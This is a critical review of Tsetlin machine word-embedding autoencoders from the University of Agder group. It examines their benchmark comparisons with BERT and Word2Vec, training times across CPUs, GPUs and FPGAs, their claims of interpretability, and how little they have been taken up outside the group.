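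### Replacing words in film reviews

The comparison with BERT uses IMDb film reviews, which classifiers have to label as positive or negative. In the Omni paper's version, the program first replaces 5% of the words in each review. For a positive review, it picks one of the word's five nearest neighbours in the embedding. For a negative review, it finds the 400 nearest neighbours and picks one of the five least similar among them. Six standard classifiers then work on the altered text. These are the average accuracies:

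| Source of replacements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.835 |
| Omni TM-AE | 0.830 |
| ELMo | 0.830 |
| GloVe | 0.813 |
| BERT | 0.811 |
| FastText | 0.733 |

The classifiers receive only the altered reviews, not the embeddings. Omni TM-AE's lead over BERT therefore means that reviews altered with its replacement words were slightly easier to classify than those altered with BERT's. It is not evidence that Omni TM-AE represents language better than BERT, which beat Gao and colleagues' best Tsetlin machine at classifying news articles directly.

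The replacements may even have lowered accuracy. In *Exploring State Space and Reasoning by Elimination in Tsetlin Machines*, a Tsetlin machine with 1,000 clauses reached 86.23% on the original IMDb reviews with s = 2, and 90.62% with s = 1. In the replacement test, one with the same number of clauses and s = 2 reached 83% with words from Omni TM-AE and 79% with words from BERT. Other settings differed, so the comparison is only rough.

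Another problem is that the replacement rule depends on the label the classifier is supposed to predict. Kadhim and colleagues describe altering each document and then classifying the altered versions. If this includes the test reviews, a classifier could recognise negative reviews partly by their ill-fitting words.

An earlier version of the test, in the two-phase paper, gave quite different results. GloVe averaged 0.71 over the same six classifiers, compared with 0.81 in the Omni paper. The two-phase TM-AE averaged 0.80, behind BERT at 0.82 and ELMo at 0.83.

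All these baselines date from 2013 to 2018. Static embeddings still have uses, and Carlson and colleagues mention low-resource settings, efficient models and applications that need interpretability. But newer ones are available. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes Model2Vec and WordLlama, two sets of static embeddings from 2024 that their developers extracted from transformer models. These would be stronger baselines than Word2Vec, but the Tsetlin machine papers do not include them.

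### Training time and hardware

Kadhim and colleagues found that training TM-AE on 100 words took 9 hours and 35 minutes, or almost six minutes per word. At that rate, a vocabulary of 40,000 words would take more than five months. Their two-phase model took six months to train on a vocabulary of that size, using a DGX H100, an Nvidia AI server. Omni TM-AE reduced the time to several days.

For FastOmniTMAE, Kadhim and colleagues report a speedup of more than five times. It comes from a test in which the model predicts whether each of 100 words is present in merged documents. Training for 100 epochs took 310 seconds, compared with 1,709 for Omni TM-AE. FastOmniTMAE's F1 score stayed above 0.6, while Omni TM-AE's fell to 0.56. (On an even split of examples, always answering "present" gives that answer an F1 of 0.67.)

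In the word-similarity test, which produces the embeddings that people would use, the time fell only from 293.1 to 242.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.2 times. Both programs ran on about 179 processor cores. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that this test used 32 clauses per word instead of 160, which left less work to run in parallel. Kadhim and colleagues did not compare training times with Word2Vec, FastText or GloVe.

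They also trained FastOmniTMAE on 44 words from RG-65 with different hardware. The times exclude the preparation of examples:

| Hardware | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Core i9 PC, one CPU thread | 57.7 |
| H100 server, one CPU thread | 87.3 |
| ZCU104 board, FPGA | 119.9 |
| Core i9 PC, integrated graphics | 262.2 |
| H100 server, GPU | 493.1 |
| ZCU104 board, one ARM core | 848.7 |

The H100 GPU took more than five times as long as a single CPU thread on the same server. The FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, was seven times faster than the small ARM processor on its own board but only half as fast as one thread of the Core i9. An FPGA could still make sense in a device with little power or space, though the benchmark does not measure energy use. The embeddings were about equally good on all the hardware, with RG-65 correlations between 0.67 and 0.70.

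Kadhim and colleagues say the GPU was slow because GPUs specialise in multiplying and adding decimal numbers, while Tsetlin machines mostly use simple logic. This can't be the whole explanation, because *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) presents a software library that trains other kinds of Tsetlin machine much faster on a GPU. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 3.99 seconds for an image-recognition version, compared with 354 seconds for an older program on one CPU thread.

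Thambawita and colleagues explain that the usual procedure leaves a GPU idle because each example involves little work and has to wait for the previous one. Their library processes examples in batches and updates the counters once per batch. On their two smallest models, a program running on 16 CPU threads was still the fastest. FastOmniTMAE trains only 32 clauses per word, so small workloads may also be part of its problem. The library does not include the word-embedding autoencoders, and it is not known whether batching would speed them up without harming the embeddings.

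## How readable the representations are, and who has taken them up

Benchmark scores give little reason to prefer a Tsetlin machine embedding to an older one, so the case for these models depends largely on whether people can read them. None of the four papers tests this on people. Their evidence is example clauses, word maps, and the argument that simple training steps are easy to trace. The original TM-AE has the best examples, while Omni TM-AE and FastOmniTMAE take most of their information from outside the readable clauses. Few researchers outside the group appear to have used the models.

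### Clauses for "surgery" and "heart"

Bhattarai and colleagues show 18 links between nine words and eleven clauses from a trained TM-AE. Two of the words are "surgery" and "heart":

| Clause | surgery | heart |
|---|---|---|
| went AND hospital | yes | yes |
| old AND disease AND patient | yes | yes |
| woman AND love | no | yes |
| injury AND game AND racing | yes | no |

If these were the only clauses for the two words, the cosine between their true-or-false embeddings would be 2 / √(3 × 3), or 0.67. A reader could see that the words are similar because they share two medical contexts, and that they differ in romance and sport. With Word2Vec, the cosine between the two words would be a sum of 300 unlabelled products.

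Bhattarai and colleagues say that the clauses capture a word's distinct meanings. This is true of "heart", which has a medical sense and a romantic one. But for "surgery", the clause "injury AND game AND racing" describes a setting in which news reports mention surgery, not a second sense of the word. The embedding does not mark the difference, so the reader has to sort the clauses into senses.

The example is also a small selection, so it shows that TM-AE can learn sensible clauses but not that most of its clauses are sensible. At most 10% of the 600 clauses connect to any one word, so nine words could have up to 540 links. Bhattarai and colleagues chose the words and show the clauses that matched most often for them. They do not report how readable the other clauses are, how long a typical clause is or how large the weights are.

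They also plot 400 words with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a plane and keeps near neighbours together where possible. They enlarge two groups, one of medical words and one of weather and geography words. The Omni TM-AE and FastOmniTMAE papers contain similar maps. The maps suggest that the embeddings place related words near each other, but t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and the distance between two clusters may mean nothing. The maps are not evidence that the embeddings are readable, because they leave out the clauses and an opaque embedding can produce an equally tidy map. Kadhim and colleagues also used their Omni map to help choose the model's settings, so its tidiness is less impressive.

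### Tests that other researchers use

*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes word intrusion, in which people look for the odd word out, as the *de facto* evaluation of interpretability. In its own test, on 200 positions sampled from SPINE and another sparse embedding, SINr-NR, people found the odd word about equally often with both.

Random sampling prevents developers from showing only their best positions. For *SPINE*, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 positions at random and put the questions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They chose each intruder from words that scored low on the tested position but high on some other position, so an intruder could not stand out merely by being an obscure word that scored low everywhere.

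*Word Equations* (2020) is a closer comparison, because its embedding labels each position with a word. Some participants got the label, such as "ant", as a hint, while others saw only the five words. The hints improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.040).

The same design would suit TM-AE. Researchers could draw clauses at random and show people four words with high weights for a clause and one word without a high weight. If the clause "went AND hospital" helped people pick out "football" from "surgery, heart, nurse, football, doctor", it would be a useful label. Nobody at Agder has published such a test for the embeddings.

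### The group's criticism of joint training

The strongest published criticism of TM-AE's readability comes from the group that developed it. In the two-phase paper, Kadhim and colleagues, including Granmo and Bhattarai, write that the original method "obscures the individual contributions of each input word". They blame the shuffling of target words during training, which they say confuses the model.

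This diagnosis is only partly right. In their description of the procedure, each training example is about a single target word, so shuffling only changes the order of the examples. The mixing happens in the shared clauses. Examples for hundreds of words can change the same counters, so those for "surgery", "heart" or another word may have added "old" to the clause "old AND disease AND patient". The weights record how strongly the clause supports each word, but not which word's examples produced the clause.

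Their remedy was to train each word separately, so that every clause for "car" comes from examples for "car". This makes it clearer where a clause came from but removes the overlap that made "surgery" and "heart" easy to compare. The second phase brings back both the shared clauses and the mixing, because the program again shuffles the target words and trains one pool of clauses on all of them.

Kadhim and colleagues argue that the result is still transparent because a reader can trace each literal back to the first phase. Their example trail, from "drive" through "road" to "smooth", is short enough to follow. However, it illustrates what the output "might include" and is not a clause from a trained second-phase model.

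### "Fox" and the 40,000 numbers

Kadhim and colleagues introduce clauses in the Omni TM-AE paper by suggesting "marriage AND love" or "family AND home" as possible clauses for "happy". The trained clause they later plot contains only "fox", which makes it useless as a description. More fitting words, such as "sad" and "angry", were below the threshold. But Kadhim and colleagues picked these words from a vocabulary of 1,600 and do not give a ranked list, so it is unclear how many irrelevant words had reached similar states.

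Each of the 40,000 numbers in an Omni embedding is easy to read because it corresponds to a known word. A reader can look up how "salt" relates to "coffee", for example. It is much harder to explain why two embeddings are similar, because their cosine similarity depends on every entry and most entries are probably negative.

In an extreme, invented example, two unrelated words each have the value −100 in 39,900 positions and 50 in the other 100, and they share no positive positions. Their cosine is 0.994. If they shared all their positive positions, it would be 1. The overlap between these positions, which represent the words a reader would naturally look at first, therefore changes the cosine by only 0.006.

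### Describing a word by what is absent

In the FastOmniTMAE paper, Kadhim and colleagues find the same split as in the Omni paper, with most words in low states and their negations in higher ones. They add that many negations are near or above the threshold for joining a clause, and conclude that an embedding without negated literals would lose much of what the model has learned. They infer this from a plot and do not report a test with the negations removed.

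They call this use of absent words "reasoning by elimination". A few well-chosen negations can be informative, as in the clause that used "NOT orange" to identify Apple the company, but thousands of them are harder to interpret. Most words are missing from most texts, so "NOT violin" would be true of nearly every example for "coffee", "surgery" and "bank". The useful information is in small differences between counters, and a reader cannot easily judge whether a state of 97 or 104 is right for "NOT violin".

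The authors reply that the model remains transparent because every position is still a word and every training step is simple. In the Omni paper, Kadhim and colleagues argue that one can see why "vehicle" contributes to both "driving" and "road" by tracing each word's training through its rewards, penalties and AND operations. They say that "vehicle", "license", "road" and "safe" reach high states for "driving", but they give no figures. They had used the same four words for "drive" in the two-phase paper.

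Tracing is possible in principle, but training one word in the similarity experiments involves 8,000 examples, each merged from 24 documents, and about 2.6 million counters. A program could log every change, but the log would be too long for anyone to read. The individual steps of a neural network are also simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but that does not make its vectors readable.

The better argument is that each Omni entry roughly measures how much more often a context word appears with the target word than without it. This is an advantage over Word2Vec, but it isn't specific to Tsetlin machines, because each column in a plain table of co-occurrence counts also stands for a named word.

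### Why "partner" is near "engineer"

In the Omni paper, Kadhim and colleagues try to explain one unexpected result. They had sorted 130 words into 13 groups, with "partner" among the relationship words, but on the t-SNE map "partner" appeared near "engineer".

To find out why, they counted documents in One Billion Word, the training corpus. "Partner" occurs with "network" in 552 documents and with "software" in 355, but with "engineer" in only 29. They concluded that "partner" belongs near the technology words because it shares their contexts.

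This is plausible, but the explanation comes from the corpus, not the embedding. Anyone could have counted the same documents to explain a Word2Vec map. The counts are also hard to interpret alone, because the paper does not report how often "partner" occurs with relationship words or how common "network" is overall.

A direct explanation would list the words that contribute most to the cosine between the embeddings of "partner" and "engineer". Omni embeddings make this possible because each contribution belongs to a named word, but Kadhim and colleagues do not provide such a list. Because the embeddings' entries are mostly negative, the list might consist largely of words that seldom appear with either "partner" or "engineer".

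### Publication and use by others

The original paper appeared as a preprint in January 2023 and in March 2024 in the Findings of EACL, a series for papers accepted outside the conference's main programme. The two-phase paper appeared at the 2025 International Symposium on the Tsetlin Machine. The FastOmniTMAE paper of May 2026 still cites Omni TM-AE as a preprint, and was under review when its authors posted it.

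There is little sign of use outside the University of Agder and Newcastle University, where Rishad Shafik, a co-author of the three later papers, works. Besides the earlier embedding models, the FastOmniTMAE paper lists two works on TM-AE, the 2024 paper on reasoning by elimination and a 2025 study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated text, both by the same group. There appears to be no independent replication. The closest thing to one is the group's own reruns of TM-AE, which scored well below the original on RG-65.

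One citation from elsewhere is in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, by Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026). Most of them work at Stanford University, but Yadav also co-wrote the TM-AE paper, so the citation is not fully independent. They use that paper only for baseline scores, which they seem to have misread. For the sentiment benchmark SST-2, they list 75.61% for an ordinary Tsetlin machine and 76.38% for one with GloVe. Bhattarai and colleagues had reported these figures for two BiLSTM neural networks, the first using TM-AE embeddings and the second using GloVe embeddings and no Tsetlin machine.

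Public discussion also seems to be sparse, apart from Granmo's own comments, some of which are in *Logical Transformer*, a code repository from Agder's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR). Granmo writes there that the group has an autoencoder for word embedding "at the level of neural networks". This fairly summarises the comparisons with Word2Vec and GloVe, but there is no comparable evidence for transformers. Granmo made all 249 recorded changes to the repository. An index of open-source projects recorded no stars or forks, though the repository had been public for less than about a year.

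### The Logical Transformer

The repository is mainly a research plan. Its central idea is that each token (a word or a piece of an image) gets its own Tsetlin machine, and that this machine is the token's embedding. To classify a text, the program would add up the votes from the machines of all the tokens in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the text is "brilliant actor":

| Token | Votes for "positive" | Votes for "negative" |
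|---|---|---|
| brilliant | +5 | −3 |
| actor | +1 | +2 |
| Total | +6 | −1 |

The program would label the text positive, and a reader could see that "brilliant" decided the result. Omni TM-AE already trains a separate machine for each word, but it turns each machine into a list of numbers instead of using its votes.

The plan also includes making a word's representation depend on its context. A prototype multiplies the profiles of two words, but these profiles are statistical and do not come from a Tsetlin machine. The top words for "heart" with "love" are "bleeding", "soul" and "valentine", while those for "heart" with "hospital" are "cardiac", "transplant" and "underwent".

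These ranked lists are easier to judge than anything in the Omni paper, partly because readers can see their mistakes. For "bank" with "river", the top-ranked word is "fargo", evidently from the bank Wells Fargo. "Jordan", "settlement" and "checkpoints" also appear, presumably from news about the West Bank.

Word order remains an open problem. Granmo considers storing a separate value for each pair of words at each of 20 relative positions. This would take 7.5 GB for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 186 GB for one of 50,000. The repository contains no results for the complete design.

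### Taking word knowledge from language models

Two 2026 papers give Tsetlin machines knowledge about words without using word embeddings in the final classifier. In semantic bootstrapping, Gao and colleagues ask GPT-4o, a large language model, for reasons why a text might belong to a category, such as "positive due to plot". GPT-4o then writes 200 short texts for each reason. A Tsetlin machine without negated literals learns to recognise these texts, and the program extracts the words whose counters are furthest above the threshold. For "positive due to plot", these include "story", "engaging" and "twist". An ordinary Tsetlin machine then trains on real texts with the relevant words added.

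The resulting classifier came within 1.7 percentage points of BERT on AG News and IMDb but was almost 9 points behind on SST-2. It does not need GPT-4o after training.

Gao and colleagues leave out negated literals at the extraction stage because they find clauses easier to read without them, the opposite of the choice in Omni TM-AE. They acknowledge that leaving them out makes negation harder to capture, and one of their examples shows the problem. The program adds "immune" and "suppression" to the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression". The clause "immune AND suppression" then links the sentence to immune evasion, a hallmark of cancer. Gao and colleagues present this as a correction, even though the sentence is negated.

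In *Clusters are All You Need*, Gao and colleagues rank the words for each cluster of news articles by adding up each word's counters across the clauses that include it. Accuracy on AG News was highest with 20 words per cluster and fell slightly with more, because some of the added words were irrelevant. The paper does not cite TM-AE. Omni TM-AE also adds up counters, but it includes negations and words that the clauses leave out.

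The short lists are easy to read, but they can mislead. In one example, the program adds "basketball" and "olympic" to a sentence about a soccer match. A later clause with "basketball" may therefore be true of a text that never mentions basketball. The program adds the word because BERT placed the text in a sports cluster, and the reasons for that placement are as hard to interpret as a GloVe vector. Both methods also describe categories or topics, not single words, so they can't directly compare "coffee" with "tea".
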